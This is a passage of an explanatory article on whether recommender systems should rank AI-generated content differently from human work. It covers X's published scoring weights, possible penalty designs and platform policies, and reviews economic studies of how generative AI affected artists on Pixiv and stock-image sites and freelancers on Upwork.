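# Should recommender systems treat AI-generated content differently from human work?

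## What does it mean for a recommender to treat AI-generated content differently?

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that chooses and orders what each user sees in a feed, a playlist or a page of search results. Video sites, music services, social networks and online shops all use one. According to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026), recommended items now make up the overwhelming majority of what people consume on such platforms. The recommender therefore largely determines the exposure of a creator's work, meaning the number of times users see it.

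Since 2022 generative AI has let anyone make text, pictures, songs and video by typing instructions. AI-generated content is material whose substance a generative model produced, with a person supplying little beyond those instructions. It competes with human work for places in the same feeds. Platforms have no common policy on it. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues read the public rules of 40 popular social media platforms in spring 2025 and found that 27 explicitly addressed AI-generated content (*Governance of AI-Generated Content*, 2026).

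Treating AI-generated content differently can mean anything from a small notice under a video to a ban, and these measures act at different points in the system.

### How a recommender builds a feed

Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, a teaching page for engineers, describes a common design with three steps. Candidate generation selects a small subset from a huge collection of items. Scoring gives each item in that subset a number for how well it suits the user. Re-ranking adjusts the order to account for things the score leaves out, such as variety and freshness.

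X (formerly Twitter) is unusually well documented because it has published much of its code. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced how the 2025 version assembles the main feed. The system first gathers about 1,700 posts from accounts the user follows and from strangers, using models of the user's interests and interactions to find the strangers' posts. Machine-learning models then predict how the user will engage with each post. Filters before and after this step remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe.

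In general form, De Pasquale and colleagues write the score as s(u, i, c), the expected value of showing item i to user u in context c, where context covers things like the time of day or the device. The platform sorts items by this number and shows the highest first. The README file that X (2026) published with its code gives a concrete version, a weighted sum of predicted actions:

S(u, i) = w₁·P₁(u, i) + w₂·P₂(u, i) + … + wₙ·Pₙ(u, i)

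Each P is the predicted probability that user u will take a certain action on item i (like it, reply to it, report it), and each w is a weight that the platform sets. In August 2026 X also published the weights, which are 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the release. The weights multiply probabilities, not counts, and a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so some readers were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes.

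The weights express the recommender's objective, the quantity its engineers want it to maximize. On most platforms that quantity is some form of engagement, partly because engagement is easy to measure, according to the researcher Ziv Epstein, quoted in Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees with You*. The choice of objective affects the quality of recommendations. Google's *Scoring* page lists click-bait and overly long items among the considerations in choosing a scoring function.

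After computing the sum, X applies hand-written adjustments. It lowers the score of each additional post by the same author, multiplies the score of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, and then moves similar posts apart. Bekavac and Mayer caution that the 0.75 in the 2025 code was only a default that X's live settings could override. The configuration Antipov describes also uses 0.75.

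### Where a penalty for AI origin would enter

A rule against AI-generated content could take the same form as X's factor for strangers. Let m(i) be 1 for human work and some number below 1 for AI-generated content. The final score is then

F(u, i) = m(i) × S(u, i)

The table below applies this to two invented videos, with X's published weights for likes, replies and reports and every other action left out.

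| | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score S | With m = 0.9 | With m = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made video | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| AI-generated video | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.073 | 0.066 | 0.058 |

Without a penalty, the AI-generated video ranks first because this user is a little more likely to like it. A factor of 0.9 doesn't change the order, but a factor of 0.8 puts the human-made video first. The order switches at about 0.86.

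Cutting an item's score by 20% can reduce its exposure by much more or much less than 20%. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that ranking concentrates attention at the top of the list, so small differences in score can produce large gaps in visibility. Among 1,700 candidates for a few dozen places, an item that loses a tenth of its score may fall behind a hundred close rivals, and then the user never sees it. An item that scores far above the rest may lose no exposure. A platform that wants a given effect on exposure therefore has to find the size of the cut by experiment.

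The penalty can also help the worst AI-generated items. If the predicted reports and blocks outweigh the likes, S is negative, and multiplying it by 0.8 brings it closer to zero. Engineers can avoid this by subtracting a fixed amount instead or by keeping all scores above zero.

Besides using the multiplier, a platform could drop AI-generated items at the candidate step, so that the model never scores them, or cap them at the re-ranking step, for example by allowing no more than two among the first ten. Unlike a multiplier, which an item with a high enough score can overcome, a cap limits the share of AI-generated items however high they score.

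Any re-ranking of this sort lowers the original score, and the platform can measure by how much. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) measures this loss for credibility, using sample feeds of 50 posts modelled on X. Its solutions range from keeping the original order to sorting only by credibility, and those in between trade some of the original score for credibility. Engineers could measure the same trade-off with the share of human work in place of credibility.

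A fourth possibility is to give the predictive model an item's origin as another input. This differs from a penalty because the model would learn which users respond well to AI-generated content, and the recommender would show more of it to them and less to others.

Some newer recommenders have no separate steps. A single model generates the list directly, and engineers steer it through a reward signal during training. *OneRec-Think* (2026) describes one such recommender, which raised the time users spent in an app by 0.159% in industrial use. These systems have no summed score to multiply by a factor, so a preference for human work would have to enter through the reward or through a filter on the finished list.

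### From fully generated to human-made

The factor m(i) treats every item as either AI-generated or human-made. In practice, items range from a picture made from a one-line prompt and posted unchanged to an ink drawing made without AI. AI-assisted work falls in between, because a person made it but used AI for part of the process, such as editing, drafting or touching up.

Platforms differ on how much AI involvement makes content AI-generated, if they define the term at all. Gao and colleagues found only nine that defined AI-generated content or a related term. TikTok's definition includes images, video and audio that machine learning "generated or modified". Pixiv, a Japanese illustration site, counts only work in which AI did all or most of the production. The art community DeviantArt does not ask for disclosure when the main focus is the artist's own and the AI component is small and insignificant.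 The essay site Medium exempts AI help with grammar, outlines and fact-checking.

A historian might research and write a twenty-minute video and have a synthetic voice read the script. Under TikTok's wording, the video is AI-generated content because a model generated the audio. Under Pixiv's wording, it probably isn't, because humans did the research, writing and editing. If the test is "substance", the video is AI-assisted work because its substance is the script.

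TikTok's wording again covers a portrait whose sky a photographer has extended with AI to fit a wide banner, while DeviantArt's would probably exempt it. But the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance, because an extension of the same size could add a crowd that was never there to a news photograph.

Music is even harder to classify. Suppose a songwriter sings her own words and melody over a backing track that a model generated. Roughly half of what the listener hears is hers, and neither "AI-generated" nor "human-made" describes the recording well. Gao and colleagues note that Spotify has introduced separate disclosures for vocals, instrumentals and post-production, which fits this case. But a recommender that uses a multiplier still has to combine the three disclosures into one number.

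A recommender could multiply each work's ranking score by m(i) = 1 − d·a(i), where a(i) is the share of the work that AI did, from 0 to 1, and d is the largest penalty. With d at 0.2, a fully generated song gets a factor of 0.8 and a half-generated one gets 0.9. This sliding factor avoids treating two nearly identical works very differently. However, someone has to decide what counts as half of a song, and creators who declare their own AI share have a reason to understate it.

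How broadly a platform defines AI-generated content determines whom it penalizes. If a platform heavily down-ranked everything that fits TikTok's wording, which TikTok uses to decide what to label, it would also penalize the historian and the photographer, who are among the human creators such a rule would presumably be meant to protect.

### The possible treatments

The table sets out the main options, roughly from the mildest to the strictest.

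| Treatment | What happens to an AI-generated item | Where the measure acts |
|---|---|---|
| No distinction | It competes on predicted response alone | Nowhere |
| Label | Users see a notice that AI made or altered it | On the screen |
| User-controlled filter | Users who choose to can hide it or see less of it | In the feeds of those users |
| Down-ranking | It appears less often or further down for everyone | Between scoring and display |
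| Exclusion from recommendations | Followers and people who search can find it, but nobody else gets it as a suggestion | At the candidate step or in a final filter |
| Upload limits | An account may post only so many items in a given period | Before the item reaches the recommender |
| Loss of payment | It circulates but earns its maker nothing | Outside the recommender |
| Ban | The platform refuses or removes it | Before the item reaches the recommender |

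In the survey by Gao and colleagues, the most common special measure was labelling, with 18 platforms having rules or systems for disclosing and labelling AI-generated content. Six limited payment for it, and four gave users some control over how much of it they see. Medium kept fully AI-generated articles out of its recommendations, while the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and the review site Yelp banned AI-generated posts and reviews. These counts date from April to June 2025, and platforms have changed their rules since.

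The table orders the measures by formal severity, but their effects may not follow that order. Multiplying an item's score by 0.01 counts as down-ranking, but in practice it excludes the item. Losing payment may end the business of someone who lives off their uploads but not matter to a hobbyist. Some measures are also harder to notice, since a creator can see a label or a ban, but lower exposure looks the same as lower interest. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* that in August 2026 X began testing a tool that shows people which labels on their account or posts might limit visibility.

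Labels can also affect ranking indirectly. If users scroll past items with an AI notice, the model learns to predict a weaker response to them, and their scores fall without any penalty in the code. If users do not mind the notice, their scores stay the same. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) takes the second view in general, arguing that platforms reward attention regardless of how a work was made and that disclosure alone does not systematically change who gets the reward.

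Making no distinction is also a choice with consequences. The recommender then gives two works with the same predicted user response the same exposure, even if one took a month to make and the other took a minute, and the maker of the second can post thousands more.

### Rules about origin and rules about quality

Each treatment above can follow from either of two kinds of rule. An origin rule applies because AI made the item. A quality or behaviour rule applies because of what the item is like or what its maker does, such as spamming, deceiving people or copying someone else's work. Of the 27 platforms with explicit policies in Gao and colleagues' sample, 25 extended their existing content rules to AI-generated content, and only five restricted posting and sharing specifically because AI was involved.

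Rules about origin and rules about behaviour, such as spam rules, often apply to the same items. An account that uploads 200 nearly identical generated videos a day breaks both an origin rule and a spam rule. A carefully made animated film from a video generator breaks only the origin rule, while a person who pastes the same advertisement under a thousand posts breaks only the spam rule. An upload limit that covers every account is a behaviour rule, even if the platform introduced it with AI in mind.

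X's system for safety labels is an example of strict treatment that applies to human and automated spammers alike. Antipov explains that posts with certain spam or malicious-link labels can stay visible to the author's followers, but X stops recommending them to strangers.

The kind of rule a platform needs depends on the harm it wants to prevent. A platform can act against deception and flooding by judging quality and behaviour, without knowing how anything was made. Displacement, meaning a fall in human creators' output, income or audience caused by AI-generated content or tools, can happen even when the AI-generated work is honest, competent and popular. Spam rules don't cover such work, but a rule based on origin does. To apply an origin rule, the platform has to identify AI-generated content correctly, and the rule also penalises items that nobody would object to on any other ground.

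If a platform introduces both kinds of rule at once and human creators then gain audience, the gain may come from the removal of spam, so crediting the origin rule would require further evidence.

### Separating cause from coincidence

Much of the evidence on displacement relies on a method called difference-in-differences, which estimates an effect by comparing how an exposed group and an unexposed group changed over the same period. Suppose an image site starts allowing AI-generated pictures in its illustration section in January but keeps them out of its photography section. Human illustrators' sales then fall by 200 pictures a month, from 1,000 to 800. Photographers' sales fall by 50, from 900 to 850, perhaps because the whole market is weak. The estimated effect of allowing AI-generated pictures is the difference between the two changes, −200 − (−50) = −150 sales a month.

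The method assumes that, without the change, illustration would have lost the same 50 sales as photography. Researchers usually check whether sales in the two groups moved in parallel in the months before. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but this cannot prove it. The method also fails if the change affects the comparison group. If some discouraged illustrators took up photography and made 30 of the 850 sales there, photography would have fallen by 80 without them, and the true effect on illustration would be −120. The simple estimate would then overstate the damage by a quarter, and part of the real loss would be work that moved to another section of the same site.

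## Does AI-generated art push human artists off image platforms?

Two image platforms come close to a natural experiment on whether AI art displaces human artists. On Pixiv, which specialises in anime and manga art, AI-generated pictures became common in one category but stayed rare in another. A large stock-image marketplace allowed AI images in some parts of its catalogue and barred them from the rest. Economists have studied both platforms using difference-in-differences and found that human artists fared worse on each.

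### Pixiv after the NovelAI launch

On October 3, 2022, the US company Anlatan added an image generator to NovelAI, its subscription writing service. Anyone could then produce convincing anime-style art for as little as $10 a month. In November, 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with 4% of new comics. The share was lower for comics because a character's hair and clothes need to stay the same in every panel, and the generator could return a different picture each time from the same instructions.

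Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, used this gap to estimate how the launch affected artists already on the site. They classified 674,668 of these artists as illustrators and 59,887 as comic artists, based on most of their earlier posts, and compared the two groups' monthly uploads from April 2021 to March 2023. Uploads from the two groups followed similar trends before the launch. Afterwards, illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to comic artists', with monthly estimates between 5% and 18%.

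Very few established artists switched to AI (0.49% of illustrators). Illustrators who joined after the launch made about 90% of the AI-generated content and posted about 15 pictures a month, ten times the rate of established illustrators.

The most productive 1% of illustrators, who had been posting more than 12 pictures a month, cut their uploads by about 15%. Groups in the middle cut theirs by 7% to 10%, and the less productive half posted 7% more. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI helped some less experienced artists with sketches and details, but they cannot observe this directly.

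They also report that output fell by 14.3% among commercial illustrators, those who mostly linked their posts to sites selling subscriptions or books, and by 9.4% among other illustrators. But each figure is relative to comic artists of the same kind, and commercial comic artists posted about 12% more after the launch, relative to other comic artists. Measured against one common baseline, commercial illustrators' output held up slightly better than other illustrators' did. The 14.3% figure therefore depends on the assumption that, without AI, commercial illustrators' output would have grown as fast as commercial comic artists' did.

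### Lost attention

Looking at pictures on Pixiv is free, but attention matters to artists because they earn money by turning viewers into subscribers, commissioning clients and book buyers. Kim and colleagues measured attention by counting bookmarks, which save a picture to a user's collection. Bookmarks per illustration fell by 28.5% to 32.4% relative to comics, depending on the statistical controls.

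This estimate compares each picture with itself over time, so it relies on pictures that artists uploaded before the launch. This means a drop in the quality of new human work cannot explain it. One flaw is that bookmarks for illustrations and comics had already diverged in August 2022, perhaps because of an unusually large comics fair that month.

Bookmarks per human illustration fell more where AI illustrations were more common. Most art on Pixiv is fan art, and AI users favoured some franchises, such as the video game *Genshin Impact*, and almost ignored others, such as *Detective Conan*. For 56 large franchises and for original work, the economists divided the number of AI illustrations per month after the launch by the number of all illustrations per month before it. By their estimates, a franchise with a ratio of 0.5 lost about 45% more of its bookmarks per human illustration than a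 franchise with a ratio of zero. Uploads fell by only about 7% more, and that relationship is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.075).

By a rough calculation, this direct competition seems to explain less than half of the 10.1% fall in uploads. When AI illustrations had a 22% share, Pixiv had about 0.28 of them for every human one, and at the estimated slope that ratio accounts for a fall of about 4%. General discouragement may explain some of the rest. Competition across franchises may also contribute, since viewers who spend time on AI pictures of one game have less time for human pictures of another.

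Some artists tried to avoid competing with AI-generated images. The 15% of illustrators who had relied most on tags that AI users favoured reduced their use of those tags by about two percentage points, from 20%. Illustrators in the most affected franchises also spread their work over slightly more franchises. Because viewers search by tag, dropping a popular tag also makes an artist harder to find.

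### Lost sales

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies one of the largest stock-image platforms. Buyers pay a subscription for a set number of images, all at the same price, and artists receive 33% of the net price of each licence. In December 2022 the platform announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. Because of copyright concerns, the platform kept AI images out of branded content, which covers images of real brands and images for news use.

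The two economists treated each search keyword, such as "tennis ball", as a separate market. They compared 1,445 ordinary keywords with 395 branded ones in a sample of 3.3 million images by about 62,000 artists. Goldberg presented a revised version of the study in May 2026. The abstract of that version, in the Ryan Institute's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026), gives different figures. The table shows both sets, and its 2025 column starts in the seventh month after the announcement.

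| Change relative to branded markets | 2025 paper | 2026 abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Active sellers | +88% | +47% |
| Sellers of human-made images | −22% | −29% |
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| New human-made images | −20% | −15% |
| Total sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of human-made images | −32% | −28% |

The introduction to the 2025 paper and Stanford's summary, *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025), give smaller increases of 78% for images and 39% for sales. Those figures are logarithmic coefficients read directly as percentages, while the table converts the coefficients to percentage changes.

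Estimates of the market's growth depend heavily on the method. When Goldberg and Lam paired ordinary markets with branded markets of similar size and sales, they estimated that total sales grew by only 26%. Estimates of human artists' losses vary less, with sales of human-made images falling by 28% to 41% across the 2025 paper's main estimate, two of its alternative methods and the 2026 revision.

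The gain for buyers is less certain. Goldberg and Lam measured an image's quality as the chance that it would have sold, based on sales before AI images arrived. The average quality of new images rose by about 1% in their main 2025 results and by 10% in their 2026 abstract. They also reported in 2025 that variety rose by 28% to 35%, but the coefficient in their main table implies a rise of about 6%, and variety among human-made images fell. According to the 2026 abstract, AI images cluster heavily around similar characteristics, which may limit their value to the market, and human artists have moved into niches.

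Goldberg told Waikar that the artists who left were probably the weaker ones, as one would hope from competition. But in their paper, Goldberg and Lam infer that some of them had held substantial market shares, because the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for human-made images rose by 539 points from an average of 1,400. The index is the sum of squared market shares, and it rises as sales become concentrated among fewer sellers.

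They also warn that niche markets are particularly at risk of production shifting almost completely to AI. The number of new images did rise more in keywords with fewer than 374 images, by about 160% against 85% in larger ones. But human-made output fell less in the small markets (13% against 25%), and so did its sales (23% against 38%). Most niche artists kept producing, even though the chance that any one of their new images would sell fell by seven percentage points, against four in the larger markets.

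Output of human-made images also fell less in markets made up mainly of pictures of people, by 17% compared with 23% elsewhere, even though AI images increased total production more in those markets. The platform requires a signed release from anyone whose likeness appears, and Goldberg and Lam suggest that this rule helps human photographers distinguish their work.

### When more images mean fewer sales

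In a simple model from the 2025 paper, a market can grow while each seller does worse. Each potential seller makes one image by hand, makes one with AI, or stays out of the market. Each buyer decides whether to search the platform. A buyer who searches sees one random image and either buys it or leaves.

Let h be the number of human-made images and a the number of AI images, both as shares of all potential sellers. Let p_h and p_a be the chances that a buyer who sees an image of each kind will buy it. The share of buyers who search is

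q = (h·p_h + a·p_a) / (h + a) + β·(h + a)

The fraction is the average chance of finding something worth buying. The last term is the attraction of a bigger catalogue, with strength β. If there are as many buyers as potential sellers, each human-made image sells q·p_h / (h + a) times on average. Adding images raises q but also divides the searches among more images.

The next table shows this calculation for 1,000 buyers and 1,000 potential sellers, with β = 1 and p_h = 0.25. The image counts are invented, whereas in the full model sellers decide whether to enter by weighing costs against expected sales.

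| | Before AI | AI images as appealing as human ones | Unappealing AI images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made images | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| AI images | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| p_a | none | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Buyers who search | 450 | 650 | 525 |
| Total sales | 113 | 163 | 66 |
| Sales of human-made images | 113 | 61 | 49 |

With appealing AI images, total sales rise by 44% while human sales nearly halve. With unappealing ones, buyers waste searches and total sales shrink, which economists call congestion. Total sales rose in the real marketplace, so Goldberg and Lam conclude that any congestion there was not severe enough to shrink it. Competition still became tougher, and the share of new images that sold fell by about five percentage points from an average of 34%.

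Real buyers do not see images at random, and Goldberg and Lam note that a platform's matching technology can shift the point at which the market starts to contract. A ranking that hides poor images, whether made by people or AI, prevents some of the waste. In the theoretical model in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang, 2026), more AI output always raises welfare when it causes little congestion, but when it causes a lot, welfare first rises and then falls. Zhang therefore recommends managing congestion instead of regulating the inputs.

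### Protest against training

Artists may also withdraw because they object to AI companies training on their work. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, studied this on Unsplash, a free stock-photo site with about 6 million pictures. In the summer of 2020, two years before image generators became widely available, Unsplash released 25,000 images for AI research and development. Photographers whose work was included then uploaded about 40% fewer pictures than comparable photographers whose work was not.

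Both groups later faced the same competition from generators, so competition alone cannot easily explain the gap between them. The photographers also did not move their pictures to Instagram, where the researchers found no significant change in activity.

The gap widened after August 2022, when tools such as Stable Diffusion became public, according to *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, an account by Esade, the business school where one of the researchers works. Affected photographers were also three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service that keeps images out of AI training. Nobody asked them why, and some may have left on principle, but the reaction was stronger among professionals than casual contributors, and professionals may not want to give away work that has become valuable.

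Something similar seems to have happened on the stock marketplace. In the six months after it announced that it would allow AI images, and before it did, the number of sellers offering human-made images fell by 16% and their output by 14%. Most of the eventual 22% fall in sellers therefore came before AI images were competing with theirs in any quantity. Sellers may have left because the policy angered them or because they reasonably expected to lose sales. Goldberg and Lam quote one contributor who asked during this period how anyone could compete with people who generate images by the hundred. NYU Stern's *When Adding is Subtracting* reports that creators on other art platforms also responded to policy, becoming less active on one that launched an AI tool and more active on one that banned AI art.

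The distinction matters for recommenders because each cause needs a different remedy. Where human pictures lose viewers because of the volume of AI uploads, as on Pixiv, ranking can restore some of their exposure. Kim and colleagues propose separate pages for human-made work and limits on mass uploads. Ranking can help less on the stock marketplace. Goldberg and Lam restricted their sample to narrow keywords, where a buyer can quickly look through hundreds of results, so many buyers probably saw both kinds of image and chose the AI one. Better ranking also won't bring back photographers who left because of AI training.

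### Why the estimates differ

Human output fell by about 10% on Pixiv, 20% on the stock marketplace and 40% on Unsplash. These figures differ partly because the studies sampled different kinds of artists. Kim and colleagues counted every artist, and the typical one posted about once a month, often with no income at stake. They note that studies restricted to professional or highly productive creators found falls of 21% to 38%. Sampling cannot explain the whole difference, because even the most productive 1% on Pixiv cut uploads by only about 15%.

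The events and periods also differ. The Pixiv data end six months after a new tool became available, before artists had fully adjusted. The marketplace figures run to early 2024 and measure the effect of allowing AI images for sale. Unsplash photographers had a more personal grievance, because their own pictures went into a training set.

The marketplace study counts people selling human-made images, so a photographer who switches entirely to AI also counts as a loss, even if their income goes up. Some of the 22% are therefore probably still selling images. On Pixiv, switching was so rare that it barely affects the result. Illustrators' total uploads fell by 10.1%, and their uploads without AI fell by 11.3%.

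### Did AI affect the comparison groups?

Comic artists on Pixiv were partly exposed to AI too, because about a fifth of them devoted more than 40% of their posts to illustrations. If AI pictures also discouraged them, the true effect on illustrators is larger than 10.1%. For bookmarks, the comparison may instead overstate the effect, since viewers who grew tired of AI illustrations and turned to comics would lower bookmarks for illustrations and raise them for comics.

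If human artists on the marketplace moved into branded content, the damage would look worse than it was. Goldberg and Lam could not follow individual buyers, so they checked for spillovers by giving more weight to the branded markets whose images least resembled those in the ordinary markets. The estimated fall in human-made images shrank from 20% to 13%, and the estimated fall in sellers from 22% to 17%. Spillovers may well have inflated the main estimates, although changing the comparison group could also change the results for other reasons.

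Subscriptions also link the markets. A buyer with a fixed monthly allowance who downloads an AI image has one fewer download for branded pictures, which would exaggerate the growth in total sales. The markets already differed before AI images arrived, when 82% of new images in branded markets sold, against 24% in ordinary ones. Their trends before the announcement were mostly parallel, but markets this different could easily react differently to some other change in the business.

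### What the labels miss

Both studies rely on sellers and artists to declare AI use. On Pixiv, artists flag their own posts, the site runs a detector, and users report suspicious pictures, such as a character with six fingers. Kim and colleagues collected the data again in May 2024 and found that the flags had rarely changed. But the flags may miss AI-assisted work, such as a generated sketch that an artist has painted over. Unflagged pictures of this kind count as human output, which would hide part of any decline in work made without AI. They might also explain some of the 7% rise among the less productive half.

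The stock marketplace defines AI images differently. It requires a label if a seller used AI for any part of an image, so a photographer who generates only a background counts as an AI seller for that picture. The platform can suspend accounts that break the rule and remove all their images. One contributor claimed on a forum that AI made up 85% to 90% of new uploads, but the figure in the study's sample was 36%. If the claim is right at all, the sample's narrow keywords may explain much of the gap. Any unlabelled AI images in the sample would count as human-made, which would make the real loss for human artists larger than the study found.

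### Comics after 2023

AI had only a mild effect on comic artists up to March 2023 because generators in 2022 could not keep a character's appearance consistent. That limit has since weakened, so the result is a poor guide to comic artists' position now. Google promoted Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, released in August 2025, partly on its ability to keep a character's appearance the same across several pictures. Repeating the Pixiv study today, with comic artists again as the comparison group, would probably understate the harm to illustrators because AI would affect both groups. Pixiv also restricted large-scale uploads in May 2023, so later data reflect both AI and the site's own rules.

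There is less evidence on artists' incomes than on uploads. Goldberg and Lam could see only whether an image had ever sold, and 73% had not. Because every image has the same price and the artist's share is fixed, a 32% fall in sales would mean roughly a third less royalty income for human-made images as a group, if repeat licences fell by the same proportion.

Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 verified professionals for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*. Most strongly opposed using the technology, and the effects they reported were overwhelmingly negative, including added stress and fewer job opportunities. Clients, bosses and colleagues were pressing some of them to use it. Without a comparison group, the survey cannot separate the effects of AI from those of a weak market. Data from image platforms miss most work that clients commission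 directly. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, examined commissioned work on China's leading art-outsourcing platform, where the sudden leak of an image generator had made anime-style pictures much cheaper to produce.

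## Does generative AI take work from freelancers, and could ranking change that?

On freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Freelancer.com, clients post jobs ranging from product descriptions to software. Freelancers bid with a price and a short proposal, and the platform chooses the order in which the client sees the bids. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, clients have posted fewer writing and translation jobs than they otherwise would have. Ranking bids can do little about that, because it affects only the jobs that clients still post.

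### The first estimates

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork. They work at universities and used public profiles, not data that Upwork had selected. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, counted job posts on a large, unnamed platform. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, analysed more than 3 million posts from a platform that asked to stay anonymous. One of Teutloff's co-authors worked at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity.

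All three teams used difference-in-differences.

| | Hui and colleagues | Demirci and colleagues | Teutloff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2022 to April 2023 | Up to eight months after ChatGPT's release | January 2021 to September 2023 |
| What they measured | Jobs and earnings per freelancer per month | Job posts | Job posts per week |
| Comparison group | Freelancers in less exposed occupations | Posts for manual-intensive work | Posts for skills that language models barely help with |
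| Text work | Jobs −2%, earnings −5.2% | −21% (writing and coding) | −24% (mostly writing and translation) |
| Image work | Jobs −2.1%, earnings −5.2% | −17% | In the comparison group |

Demirci and colleagues also found that the remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and paid more. According to Teutloff and colleagues, the losses were concentrated in jobs of three weeks or less.

### Why 2% and 21% can both be right

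Hui and colleagues measured work per freelancer, while the other two teams counted posts. If some freelancers stop looking for work when posts become scarce, the rest share the remaining work, so work per person falls less than the number of posts does. The Upwork data also include only profiles still active in April 2023, so they exclude anyone who had already closed an account.

The 2% figure probably understates the loss for another reason. Hui and colleagues estimated it with a function that works like a logarithm but accepts zeros, and most freelancers started no new job in most months, so the result is not a true percentage. Their other estimates are easier to interpret. The chance that a writer started any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of its earlier level, and writers who did find work took 4.7% fewer jobs. Together these imply that writers started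 roughly 14% fewer jobs, much closer to the estimates from job posts.

The table's 24% fall in posts for writers and translators is relative to skills that language models barely affected, for which posts rose by about 17% after ChatGPT's release. The absolute fall was therefore about 11%, since 1.17 × 0.76 is 0.89. Teutloff and colleagues put it at 7% because they subtract one percentage from the other instead of compounding them.

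The changes are larger in narrower categories. Teutloff and colleagues summarise the falls for skills that AI can substitute for as 20% to 50%. Posts for blog writing fell by 20%, translation between Western European languages by 23%, and "About us" pages by 59%. Posts for building AI chatbots nearly tripled.

The teams also classify coding differently. Demirci and colleagues group it with writing as prone to automation. Teutloff and colleagues put most programming among the skills that AI speeds up without replacing the expert. They found no significant change in posts for that group as a whole, but posts in it that asked for novices fell by about 15%.

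### Did image work suffer?

Hui and colleagues and Demirci and colleagues both found losses in image work after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022. Teutloff and colleagues classified skills by what ChatGPT could do at its release, when it could not yet make pictures, so they put most graphic design in their comparison group of unaffected skills. Removing it barely changed their results, which suggests that design posts had not fallen far behind the rest of that group.

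Part of the disagreement may come from how broad the categories are. A client who wants an illustration can often take one straight from an image generator, but a brochure or a slide deck also needs layout, text and corrections. Recent Upwork figures fit this explanation. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares the first half of 2025 with the first half of 2026 and finds that art and illustration lost about 11% of its share of all posts, while graphic, editorial and presentation design lost only about 1%. This doesn't settle the dispute, since Hui and colleagues found losses for design, image editing and art taken together.

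### The picture in 2026

The early studies stop in 2023, and the researchers expected further declines. In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, a summary of their Upwork study, Hui and colleagues note that the declines were still growing when their data ended. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, extended the record to March 2026, using the Upwork profiles of 49,610 freelancers who had won at least one contract in 2022. After ChatGPT's release, contracts fell by 7% in the most exposed categories, such as translation, relative to unexposed ones such as audio production. Over the final year of data, the gap was 9.6%. These estimates use a logarithm adapted for zeros, so they probably understate the true declines.

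Siddiq and Zhang also studied what helps freelancers win contracts. For each quarter, they built a model that predicts a freelancer's number of contracts from their self-description, credentials, reputation on the platform and hourly rate. They measured each factor's contribution to a prediction by averaging what it adds to every possible combination of the others. In the most exposed categories, the combined contribution of the first three factors fell by 7.8%, while that of hourly rate rose by 1.1%.

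These results show a shift in weight towards price, but they don't show that price now matters more than experience. Part of the 7.8% fall reflects lower demand, because the contributions add up to predicted demand. Price's contribution rose even though demand fell, so that rise is stronger evidence. In the final year, the gap in demand between higher-priced and lower-priced freelancers narrowed by about 8% more in the most exposed categories than in unexposed ones. Over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, the estimate was 3% and not statistically significant.

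One possible reason is that AI helps weaker writers more than strong ones, so clients have less reason to pay extra for a strong one. That would fit the earlier Upwork study, where experienced and highly paid freelancers lost at least as much as others.

Chin and colleagues give a more hopeful account, but they work for two companies with a stake in the answer. Upwork earns its revenue from clients and freelancers, and OpenAI sells a tool that may replace some of those freelancers. The researchers compared more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations with Upwork posts. Content writing made up 14.5% of the conversations but only 1.3% of the posts. From the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, content-writing posts fell at more than twice the rate of Upwork posts overall.

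If ChatGPT is replacing freelancers, categories of work where people use it heavily should make up a shrinking share of Upwork posts, and categories where they use it lightly should make up a growing share. This held in 43 of 63 categories, including video and animation, which people seldom ask ChatGPT about and which gained share. Clients also offered fixed budgets about 52% higher for AI-related projects than for other projects in the same category and month. This was mainly because the projects were bigger, as the hourly rates offered were only about 1.5% higher. These comparisons are descriptive, and a category's share of posts does not show how many jobs disappeared.

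Freelance markets probably react faster than ordinary employment because clients buy separate tasks and have no staff to lay off. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the wider evidence, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) report that effects on the Danish labour market were smaller than 1%.

### Jobs that never reach the ranking

A restaurant owner who would once have paid a freelancer to write an "About us" page can now ask a chatbot to write it. If she does, she won't post the job, so the freelance platform will have no bids to rank.

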